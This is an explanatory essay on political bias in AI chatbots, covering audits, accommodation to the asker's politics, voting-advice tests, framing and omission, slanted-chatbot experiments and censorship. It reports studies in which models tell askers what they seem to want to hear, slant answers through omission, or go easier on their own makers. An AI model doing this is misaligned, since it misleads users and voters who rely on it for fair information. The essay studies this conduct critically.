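Anthropic followed in November with a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same request written from opposite political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. However, a pair can count as even-handed when both replies are equally one-sided, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its replies.

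The loaded and opposing requests make these tests more realistic than questionnaires, because real users reveal their politics in what they ask. However, each company defined bias, wrote the prompts and used its own model as the judge, which may miss biases it shares with the model it grades. Anthropic published its materials so that others could repeat the test. Neither company tested how its assistant answers a user it has talked with for months.

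### How answers change with the questioner

Törnberg and Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam examined whether questionnaires and survey comparisons measure only the model. In April 2026, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's political typology quiz, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

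The researchers first asked the questions without saying who was asking. All six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the Political Compass Test, average scores ranged from −0.42 for Llama to −1.23 for Gemini and DeepSeek, on a scale from −2 to +2. On the typology quiz, they ranged from −0.18 to −0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1. The models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the survey questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

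The researchers then repeated both questionnaires and the 500 most divisive survey questions, adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". The table shows the effect on the survey questions. Its last column comes from a separate test with 30 of the most divisive questions, in which each model first predicted which answer the asker wanted to hear.

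| What the model knew about the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often the model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the proportion of Democratic-leaning answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. GPT-5's score on the Political Compass Test went from about −1.07 to +0.47, and four of the other models also crossed from left to right. GPT-4o moved right but remained left of center, at −0.50.

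The progressive sentence had much less effect. The average shift to the right for a conservative was about eight times the shift to the left for a progressive, measured by Wasserstein distance. The researchers repeated the main conditions three times and found the same imbalance in every model.

### Whether audits measure accommodation

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models infer that an anonymous political questionnaire comes from someone who prefers left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI changed their answers little. If they are right, a political audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit the person it assumes is auditing it.

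They still call the lean real. Every model answered more like Democrats under the ordinary prompt, and the lean appeared on all three instruments, including one whose imbalance favours the right. It also largely persisted when the asker had no obvious politics. The models answered a student doing civics homework much as they answered an anonymous asker. For an "ordinary American" and a retiree filling in a postal survey, they moved right by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. The shift for the ordinary American was only about 7% of the shift for the conservative, so a user who gives no hint of their politics will probably still get answers that lean left.

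The evidence that the lean comes from accommodation is weaker. Models that started further left tended to move further right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model with firm left-wing commitments should have moved less. But there are only six models, and if they all ended up giving roughly the same conservative answers, the correlation could simply reflect that those that started further left had further to move. Similarly, the progressive sentence may have had little effect because the models were already near the left end of the scale.

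A model's guess about which answer the asker wants is also hard to interpret. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might pick it as the one the asker wants simply because people usually want correct answers. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such guesses may not reflect the computation that produced the model's own answer.

A model might also interpret "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Bernardelle and colleagues found a comparable imbalance when they told seven openly available models to play 200,000 invented personas, then added political labels. Right-wing authoritarian labels moved all seven models in the expected direction. Left-libertarian labels had mixed effects, and moved three of the four smallest models in the opposite direction on economics. So the imbalance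 in Törnberg and Schimmel's results doesn't by itself show that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

Whatever the cause, an advisor that knows its user is conservative could lean right even if an audit finds that the same model leans left. The default lean would then matter most for people who rarely reveal their politics, and on subjects where their opinions are hard to guess. This is an extrapolation from Törnberg and Schimmel's study, which used single questions with an explicit political label and no system prompt, so commercial assistants might respond differently. In Jain and colleagues' study, a student's past conversations affected a model's political explanations only when the model could infer the student's views very accurately.

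### Explanations of the left lean

**Training text.** A model learns from published text, which may contain more left-leaning than right-leaning material. Meta said in 2025 that leading models "historically have leaned left" and blamed the training data available on the internet. When Shangbin Feng and colleagues (2023) trained models further on partisan news and social media, the models' political scores moved towards the source's side.

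The main objection is that the lean seems to appear later, during post-training. David Rozado (2024) gave political tests to models before post-training, and their average scores were close to the centre. However, he considered these results inconclusive because the models often answered incoherently. Debevc and colleagues show that incoherent answers can produce a central score whatever the training text contained.

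**Raters' preferences.** Santurkar and colleagues found that models without post-training were closer in opinion to moderate, lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthier ones. The raters who judged the models' answers may therefore have passed on their own views. This is hard to check because companies publish little about their raters' politics. Raters also follow the company's written guidelines, so a preference that looks like theirs may be the company's. Different companies use different raters, yet models from the United States and China lean the same way on American questions. Some developers train new models on text written by older ones, which could spread a lean from one company's raters to another company's models.

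**Developers' choices.** Many people interpret the left lean as evidence that developers have built their own politics into their models. Developers can influence a lean, intentionally or not, when they write rules on subjects such as hate speech and discrimination. Meta said it wanted to remove bias from Llama and have it explain both sides of contentious issues. Llama 4 Maverick then had the weakest lean of the six models on the Political Compass Test, although this doesn't prove that Meta's efforts were responsible. Llama 4 also had the lowest score in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, so a weak lean on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee balanced treatment.

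Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Alignment means training a model to follow chosen values, commonly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness in practice includes avoiding prejudice and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive politics. Honesty means following expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. Hagendorff adds that developers' rules leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. He concludes that researchers who treat the left lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

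He is right that a model shouldn't deny climate change to appear neutral. An answer that follows good evidence isn't slanted just because one party dislikes it. But leaving out loyalty and authority seems to be a choice that developers could make differently, which counts against his claim that the lean is inevitable. Conservatives also appeal to harm, such as harm to unborn children or crime victims, and a rule against causing harm doesn't settle whose harm matters most.

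The evidence on honesty is mixed. Hagendorff cites work by Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training a scoring model to prefer truthful statements made it lean left. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but weaker or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. His comparison of left-wing and right-wing governments is even weaker evidence, because it relies on correlations with outcomes, such as life expectancy, that may have other causes. Törnberg and Schimmel's results are also hard to reconcile with his argument. A single sentence about the asker was enough to reverse the left-leaning answers of models that had already been aligned, which shouldn't happen if alignment required those answers.

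Alignment happens during post-training and depends on both raters and written rules, so these explanations overlap. To separate them, researchers would need to test the same model after each stage of training, with full details of the text and ratings used. Few companies release these details.

### Models and topics that do not fit

Most of this evidence concerns issues that divide American parties. Tanise Ceron and colleagues (2024) tested models on statements from European voting aids. They found that larger models favoured environmental protection and the welfare state but took right-wing positions on law and order. The models had no consistent leaning on migration or foreign policy.

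*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, mostly about international disputes and politics in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. All nine supported Ukraine over Russia and described Palestinians as oppressed and American foreign policy as imperialist. DeepSeek was the only model to side with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, including minority rights and the South China Sea. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most left-leaning models on the Political Compass Test, so a single left-right score would not show DeepSeek's agreement with the Chinese government.

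xAI has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative to other models, but Grok-3-mini agreed with the rest on women's rights and American imperialism. It did differ from most of them in supporting a role for religion in politics. It also had the most stable opinions, changing its position on only five of the 24 issues when the researchers varied the prompts, while Mistral-7B changed on 19.

Changing the language of the question affected the models' answers more than any other change the researchers made. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to favor the country whose language was used. Alali and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Debevc and colleagues also found differences between languages, but think these reflect drift in the measurement more than distinct cultural reasoning. Under either explanation, a bilingual citizen's choice of language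 could affect their advisor's answer.

The study may exaggerate how readily models take sides. Many of its questions asked which of only two options, such as Russia or Ukraine, was justified. A user who asked about the war without that restriction might have received a summary of both positions.

### Audits of voting advice in the Netherlands

A questionnaire score doesn't show which party an assistant would recommend. The Dutch data protection authority has tested chatbots' recommendations by comparing the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids.

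The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its first audit of chatbot voting advice eight days before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that four chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The two parties together won about 30% of the vote in the election.

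The chatbots recommended parties nearer the centre much less often. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) names the centre-right VVD and the centre-left D66, which later narrowly won the election. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the chatbots hardly ever recommended the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when the user's answers exactly matched the party's positions.

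These results don't fit a general tilt to the left, since the chatbots recommended the far-right PVV most often. Instead, they seem to have sent right-leaning voters to one prominent party and left-leaning voters to another. Someone who used these chatbots would have got an exaggerated impression of how polarised Dutch politics is.

The authority tested five chatbots before the municipal elections of March 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Many parties in Dutch municipal elections exist in only one town. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that when a chatbot named a first choice, it chose a local party in 1% of cases, although such parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. A good advisor's recommendations need not match the vote exactly, since voters may support a local party because they know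 its candidates, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

The chatbots also struggled to name any real local parties, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. Even so, they declined only 7% of requests for voting advice. The authority suggests that training data contains less information about local parties, and that this information may be less detailed or out of date.

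### Tilt, ignorance and factual error

An advisor can give bad political advice because it favours a side, knows too little about the parties, or gets facts wrong. The Dutch authority said after its first audit that the chatbots were not deliberately biased, and after its second that they could unintentionally disadvantage local parties.

A chatbot can appear to have a political leaning because it lacks information about some parties. Suppose it has plenty of information about one left-wing party and one right-wing party, but very little about the other 13. It might correctly identify a voter as moderately conservative, then recommend the only right-wing party it has much information about. Erikson also cites research suggesting that chatbots are fairly good at identifying what a party stands for but don't consistently match positions to ideologies.

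An auditor could find out whether the chatbot lacks information or is biased by repeating the test with every party's manifesto in the prompt. If the chatbot then recommends the CDA to voters who agree with the CDA, it probably lacked information before. If it still recommends the PVV to them, the cause lies in how it compares the parties. Providing the manifestos would also be a simple remedy, if the chatbot used them accurately.

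The Dutch government said in an answer to parliamentary questions that AI voting aids remained unreliable even with strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). It cited a report by the broadcaster RTV Utrecht that one aid had recommended parties that weren't standing.

The same answers can also score very differently on accuracy and bias. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an American test from 2024, experts judged about half of 130 answers about elections inaccurate but only a small portion biased. One false answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. These models are now obsolete, but the example shows why a single score for "reliability" can be misleading. Voters can check on an official website whether they can vote by text message, but no official source can tell them which party is right for them. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging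 AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned audit that will compare chatbots on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions they answer.

A recommendation for a left-wing candidate may show none of these faults. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Los Angeles voter whom Claude advised to support Karen Bass had asked it for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. An auditor who saw only the recommendation might count it as evidence that Claude leans left. To find out whether it does, the auditor would also need to know what Claude told a conservative who asked for the same kind of help.

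## Framing and omission in answers that contain no falsehood

Most answers about politics don't recommend a candidate, but an advisor can still use framing or omission to favour one side without telling its user anything false. Framing means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis, wording or order. Omission means leaving out true, relevant information that would change the reader's conclusion.

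Suppose someone asks, "Has our town's 20 mph speed limit worked?" In the first year, road injuries fell from 50 to 40, and the drive across town took about two minutes longer. Every sentence in this table is true.

| Method | In favour of the limit | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The drive takes two minutes longer, but injuries fell by a fifth. | Injuries fell by a fifth, but the drive takes two minutes longer. |
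| Emphasis | Ten fewer people suffered injuries in a single year. | Someone who drives across town and back every day loses 24 hours a year. |
| Caveats | Injuries fell by a fifth. The two-minute delay is only an estimate. | The drive takes two minutes longer. The fall in injuries may be chance. |

Omitting a fact can matter more than any of these. Suppose injuries also fell by 15% in nearby towns that kept their old limits. The new limit might then explain only about a quarter of the town's 20% fall, but a reader who isn't told about the other towns will probably credit the new limit with the whole fall.

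Checking each sentence won't reveal this gap. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* criticizes official guidance on chatbots for telling civil servants to look for errors and discrimination without explaining how to detect answers that are accurate but skewed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 ways a model can slant an answer, including burying a point mid-paragraph and hedging only the inconvenient facts. Some, such as misrepresenting an opponent's argument, involve falsehood, but many don't.

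### How omission changes a conclusion

Suppose that ten considerations bear on a ballot measure, five for it and five against. All are true, independent and equally strong, and each doubles the odds for its side. A voter who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends up where they began:

odds that the measure is good = 2⁵ ÷ 2⁵ = 1

Suppose a voter starts at even odds that a measure is good, and each consideration doubles or halves those odds. If an advisor relays four considerations in favour and one against, the odds become 2⁴ ÷ 2¹ = 8 to 1. The voter is then 89% confident that the measure is good, although the full evidence is evenly balanced.

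The voter's arithmetic is correct, but they wrongly assume that the five considerations are a fair sample, in which case the missing ones would be as likely to favour one side as the other. The single point against the measure encourages this assumption. Without it, the odds would be 16 to 1, but the voter might notice that the answer was one-sided.

A lopsided answer doesn't prove that the advisor is slanted, because an impartial advisor that picked five of the ten considerations at random would choose four in favour and one against about 10% of the time. Three such answers in a row, all favouring the same party, would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. A slant is therefore much easier to detect across many answers than in a single one.

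A personal advisor could also tailor what it omits to its user. If it knows that a voter's child has asthma, it could change that voter's mind by leaving out a ballot measure's effect on air pollution, and an auditor might regard the same omission as minor.

### What a reader can infer from silence

A sceptical listener can sometimes overcome selective omission. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a model in which a salesman decides what to tell buyers about a product, and the buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

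Buyers have good reason to assume that a silent seller's product is bad if sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are. Buyers can't tell silent sellers apart, so they treat them all alike. The seller with the best product in the silent group therefore gains by providing proof. This lowers buyers' opinion of the sellers who are still silent, and the best of those now gains by providing proof too. Eventually only the sellers with the worst products stay silent.

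Suppose the voter knows that there are ten considerations and that the advisor wants the measure to pass. After hearing four in favour and one against, the voter assumes that the five missing considerations are all unfavourable. That makes four in favour and six against, or odds of 1 to 4. The advisor would do better to mention the fifth consideration in favour. The voter would then assume that the remaining four are unfavourable, count five on each side and correctly arrive at even odds without hearing all the evidence.

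This only works if the voter has some idea of what the advisor could have said. A voter who thinks there are only six considerations will assume that one unfavourable point is missing and end up at 4 to 1. One who thinks the answer covers everything will stay at 8 to 1. But people often consult an advisor because they don't know what the relevant considerations are.

Trust also keeps voters from reasoning this way. Buyers know a salesman wants to sell, but a voter who believes an advisor is impartial has no reason to think its omissions favour one side. Even a suspicious voter couldn't reason this way without knowing which side the omissions favoured.

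Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching slides about company managers, adds that silence is ambiguous when a manager may have no information or when disclosure is costly. Both exceptions could apply to an advisor. It may find little or nothing about a candidate, as ChatGPT did with one of Adam Johnson's candidates. It may also leave something out to keep an answer short.

A user can partly counter omission by asking for the strongest points on the other side. To keep hiding them, the advisor would then have to refuse, offer weaker points or lie, and a false statement is easier to check than an omission.

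### Framing in everyday conversations

Chatbots often frame their answers even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and invented users. The conversations began with questions from Reddit about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. In some, the researchers told the model to be persuasive. A language model then labelled the persuasion techniques in the replies.

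When the models were not instructed to persuade, 34% of their replies used framing, compared with about 5% of human comments on the same Reddit posts. GPT-5 used framing about eight percentage points more often than average. Logical appeals were more common than framing, appearing in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human comments.

Almost every AI reply contained at least one persuasion technique, but the list of techniques includes giving reasons and citing evidence, which people who ask for advice usually want. Poungpeth and colleagues themselves warn that using a technique doesn't show that a message persuades. The labels also don't record which side a frame favours.

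The instruction to persuade raised the use of framing by 18 percentage points and cut the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect from about 21% to 4%. A drop in prompts to reflect may therefore be a better warning sign than framing, since some framing is unavoidable.

These figures are less precise than they look. Agreement between two experts labelling AI replies averaged 0.60 across techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.91 for Reddit comments. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones, especially from people who have used the same assistant for months.

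### Experiments with slanted chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether slanted answers change people's opinions and decisions. They recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans online and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without saying it might be biased. All three used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers made two of them slanted by adding hidden instructions to participants' messages.

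In one task, participants asked a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot reduced support among members of both parties, compared with the neutral one. The conservative chatbot increased support among Democrats but not significantly among Republicans, many of whom may already have agreed.

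On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot raised support no more than the neutral one, which had also moved both groups to the left. Evidently, a chatbot can push opinion in one direction even without partisan instructions.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, when the chatbot leaned towards the opposing party. An asterisk marks a change that differed significantly from the change among members of the same party who used the neutral chatbot.

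| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7* | +5.0* |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6* |
| Veterans | +5.5* | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's slant, though only four differed clearly from the neutral group's.

Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. They found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the chatbots used, such as appeals to values or authority (p = 0.07). But the chatbots framed the budget differently (p ≤ 0.001). The conservative chatbot talked more about security and the safety of citizens. The paper is inconsistent about the liberal chatbot, which emphasised fairness and economics according to the results section, but economics and health and safety according to the discussion.

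This suggests that the slant lay mainly in which aspects of the budget each chatbot raised. However, a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the techniques were the same. The researchers also didn't vary framing on its own, so the changes may have had other causes. For instance, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and a slanted chatbot could have told them what to do.

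Just over half (54%) of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. The researchers found no sign that recognising the bias protected them, but the study was too small to settle this. The finding is also early and comes from an old model. Participants sent about five messages on average to a chatbot they had never used before, and the researchers measured their views immediately afterwards.

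In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots, which favoured an increase, favoured a cut or stayed neutral. All three were meant to provide the same accurate facts. On an eight-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the pro-increase chatbot, but fell by 0.44 with the pro-cut chatbot and 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the pro-increase chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral one's.

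Wise and colleagues instructed both slanted chatbots to convince the user and to draw on fiscal conservatism, so their experiment varied which side the chatbot argued for more than how it framed the facts. This weakens their conclusion that framing alone can influence people. A third of conservatives favoured more spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, compared with a quarter after talking to the neutral one. Wise and colleagues take this as evidence that arguing against people's values could backfire, but the difference was only three people.

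### Covert political bias

Researchers can look for a political slant in ordinary models by asking about matching topics from both political sides and comparing the answers. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, did this in May 2026. They define covert political bias as unequal treatment of such topics, which someone reading only one answer could easily miss.

In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings, including sexual abuse and colonialism. It declined to write a blanket attack when given the same request about Islam. Instead, it criticised particular laws and extremist movements, and stressed that many Muslims reject them. Either answer might seem reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

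The test contains 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked each model to explain or argue that each topic was good, bad, right or wrong. With five versions of each request, this produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model. GPT-5.5 then scored the answers in two ways:

- **Sentiment consistency** measures how similarly a model writes about the two topics. The judge reads both answers together and records no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
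- **Helpfulness consistency** measures how fully a model does what the user asked. The judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
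| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Phan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's test of even-handedness, and all three scored 90% or 91%. The test requires a model to be equally helpful to both sides, but a model can do that and still write about them in different tones. The sentiment score measures the size of these differences in tone but not which side they favour, so the low sentiment scores don't by themselves show that the models favour the left.

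Despite its name, helpfulness consistency doesn't compare how much a model helps the left and the right. If the three ratings count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that fully helps the left and refuses to help the right would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both.

The metric also penalises a model for adding caveats or the other side's arguments. This makes sense for the test's requests, which all ask for one side, but a voter who wants advice on a ballot measure needs to hear both. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the public instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, a change some users would consider an improvement.

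### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training raised both of Qwen3-14B's scores. It uses reinforcement learning with an AI judge instead of human raters, and needs only about 1,000 prompts.

The researchers first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each political topic. Qwen then wrote its own answers, and Gemini placed each one on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning example) to 5 (like the right-leaning one). An answer in the middle earned the most for balance. Gemini also rated how useful the answer was, and the researchers multiplied the two:

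reward = balance × helpfulness

Phan and colleagues multiplied the scores for helpfulness and balance, so a useless answer earned nothing. If they had added the scores, a refusal to discuss the topic could have earned a reward for being perfectly balanced. On about half the prompts, they rewarded helpfulness alone, to discourage the model from avoiding a position. They argue that training only for balance would produce vague answers, while training only for helpfulness would produce a model that argues whatever the user requests and keeps its covert bias.

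The training also raised Qwen's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%, although that test's prompts differ substantially from those Phan and colleagues used. The training moved Qwen's policy preferences towards the centre too, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Claude Opus 4.7 also scores −5.0, but Qwen's sentiment consistency after training was 22 points higher than Claude's, so two models with similar political leanings can differ greatly in covert bias.

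These results come from one small model and from requests with no conversation history. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a bias might appear only over many messages, for example after a user reveals an opinion while discussing something else. They also measured only the models' text, not whether such unequal answers change anyone's opinions.

### Whether paired topics deserve equal treatment

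The sentiment score relies on the assumption that a fair model would write about both topics in a pair in much the same way. This is reasonable for pairs such as two political movements or two television presenters. It is harder to defend when the test pairs drug decriminalisation with the War on Drugs, Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump, or empathy with logic. Trump has been president and Sanders hasn't, so an accurate account of Trump would include more decisions to praise and criticise. Evidence about a drug policy's consequences may also be stronger on one side.

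A perfectly fair model therefore might not score 100%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's 47.4% doesn't mean that half of its answers are biased. The test is more useful for comparing models, because it gives them all the same pairs. Some mismatches may also cancel out if they favour different sides. A large difference between two answers is a good reason to read both, but someone still has to decide whether the facts justify the difference.

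Phan and colleagues' list of techniques counts giving equal weight to unequal arguments as a form of bias, but their training rewards the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer. They say the training preserves consensus positions and targets only contested framing. But a subject can be politically contested even when the evidence clearly favours one side, as with climate change. They also acknowledge that if one of Gemini's examples is more extreme than the other, the trained model will learn a skewed standard of balance.

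Changing only an argument's stated source is a cleaner way to test for unequal treatment. AlgorithmWatch did this with an argument for nuclear power that it asked a model to rate. The model gave it 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's response described the foundation as opposed to nuclear power and as an implausible source for this argument. The argument was equally strong in both cases, although suspecting a false attribution isn't unreasonable. This was a small demonstration, so it can't show how often the stated source changes models' ratings.

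### How reliable AI judges are

Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to train their system and GPT-5.5 to evaluate it. Using different models makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned to score well with one judge. The researchers also report that other leading models rank the systems in the same order.

The judges may share political biases, so their agreement may not show that they are right. GPT-5.5 also scored its own answers. The training relied on AI judgements of what leans left or right, and the researchers haven't tested it on examples that people wrote and labelled.

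AI judges can also miss omissions. A judge that compares two answers may detect that only one includes historical context. But if both leave out the same kind of information, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

The Polistemics benchmark suggests that AI judges are least reliable when assessing softened rhetoric. Peters and colleagues had three models check answers about party positions for praise, criticism, loaded language, opinions presented as facts, and softened rhetoric. Agreement was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the first four, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.79 on softened rhetoric. Repeated verdicts from the same judge also disagreed most often on softened rhetoric. This is worrying for research on framing, because a softened phrase is a much subtler slant than open praise. The benchmark also had no additional human check.

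### Answers based on known evidence

Peters and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short statements of parties' positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then asked each model where the parties stood. Because the researchers supplied the evidence each model needed, they did not have to match topics and could check what each answer left out.

With clear evidence about the German parties, the models averaged 97% across measures of accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence. The average fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant statement, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a contradictory one.

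GPT-5.4 always declined to answer when the statement was missing. Claude and Qwen usually said they lacked evidence but often answered from memory anyway, and most of those answers matched the party's real position. When the evidence was vague, the models told the user about its limits in only 61% of cases, so a voter could easily mistake a guess for a party's stated policy.

When two statements about a German party conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often reported only the first, so a voter reading the answer wouldn't learn of the conflict. The order of the statements could explain this, but the first statement also tended to match the party's original position, so the models may have favored the one that agreed with their training data. The preference didn't appear in the Dutch test.

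The models also softened the parties' language. In the German test, the size of this effect varied by party, particularly for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. Replacing the parties' names with neutral labels reduced the effect for GPT-5.4, which suggests that the model was responding to the name as well as the text. However, the researchers had made the parties' statements more intense when rewriting them for the test, so some of the apparent softening may have brought the language closer to what the parties actually said.

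Softer language could help or harm a party. A milder summary might make the AfD seem more acceptable to moderate voters, but it might also make it less attractive to people who want radical change.

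## Who can steer an advisor, and by what routes

Language models often soften or omit things without anyone asking them to. But several parties can also slant an advisor's answers on purpose. They include the company that developed the model, the company that runs the service (often the same one), its owner, its advertisers, a government with power over any of them, and anyone who publishes a web page the advisor might read. These parties have six main routes to the user.

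| Route | Who controls it | What it changes | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and to some extent anyone whose text it collects | What the model knows and treats as normal | The developer's staff. Outsiders rarely see the data. |
| Post-training | The developer | Which of many possible answers the model prefers | The developer's staff. Outsiders can compare answers but not see the cause. |
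| System prompt | The company running the service | Any answer, from the moment of the edit | Staff, and everyone if the company publishes it |
| Retrieved web pages | The company running the search, and whoever wrote the pages | Answers on the subjects those pages cover | Anyone who opens the links |
| Advertising | The company running the service, and its advertisers | What appears beside an answer, or the answer itself | Users if the ad has a label, otherwise mainly staff and advertisers |
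| Stored knowledge of the user | The company running the service, and partly the user | How an answer fits one person | Users can often read the stored notes, but not see their effect |

### Training data and post-training

In June 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, asked users of his social network X to reply to a post with "divisive facts" for training Grok. He wanted claims that were politically incorrect but true, according to the record of his posts in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). The request shows what Musk wanted Grok to learn, but not whether xAI used the replies or whether they changed Grok's answers.

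The clearest case of deliberate political control comes from China. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services there to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it is not supposed to answer.

For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from inside and outside China 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and the answers they did give were shorter and more often inaccurate. Unlike a refusal, a short answer that leaves out a dissident's imprisonment doesn't alert the user that something is missing.

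A company can censor a chatbot's answers in the app or in the model itself. When DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in January 2025, users of its app saw it begin to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, then replace the text with a refusal, which pointed to a filter in the app. But copies that people ran on their own computers also repeated Chinese government positions, so some of the slant was in the model. The American company Perplexity later trained R1 further on censored topics and reported that it now answered them openly. That result doesn't settle whether DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow the government's line or R1 had learned the slant from already censored Chinese text.

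Developers also have their own reputations to protect. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models go easier on the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments in 25 ways. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers adjusted for how favourable each model was overall and how serious each scandal was, to isolate the extra favour that models showed their own maker.

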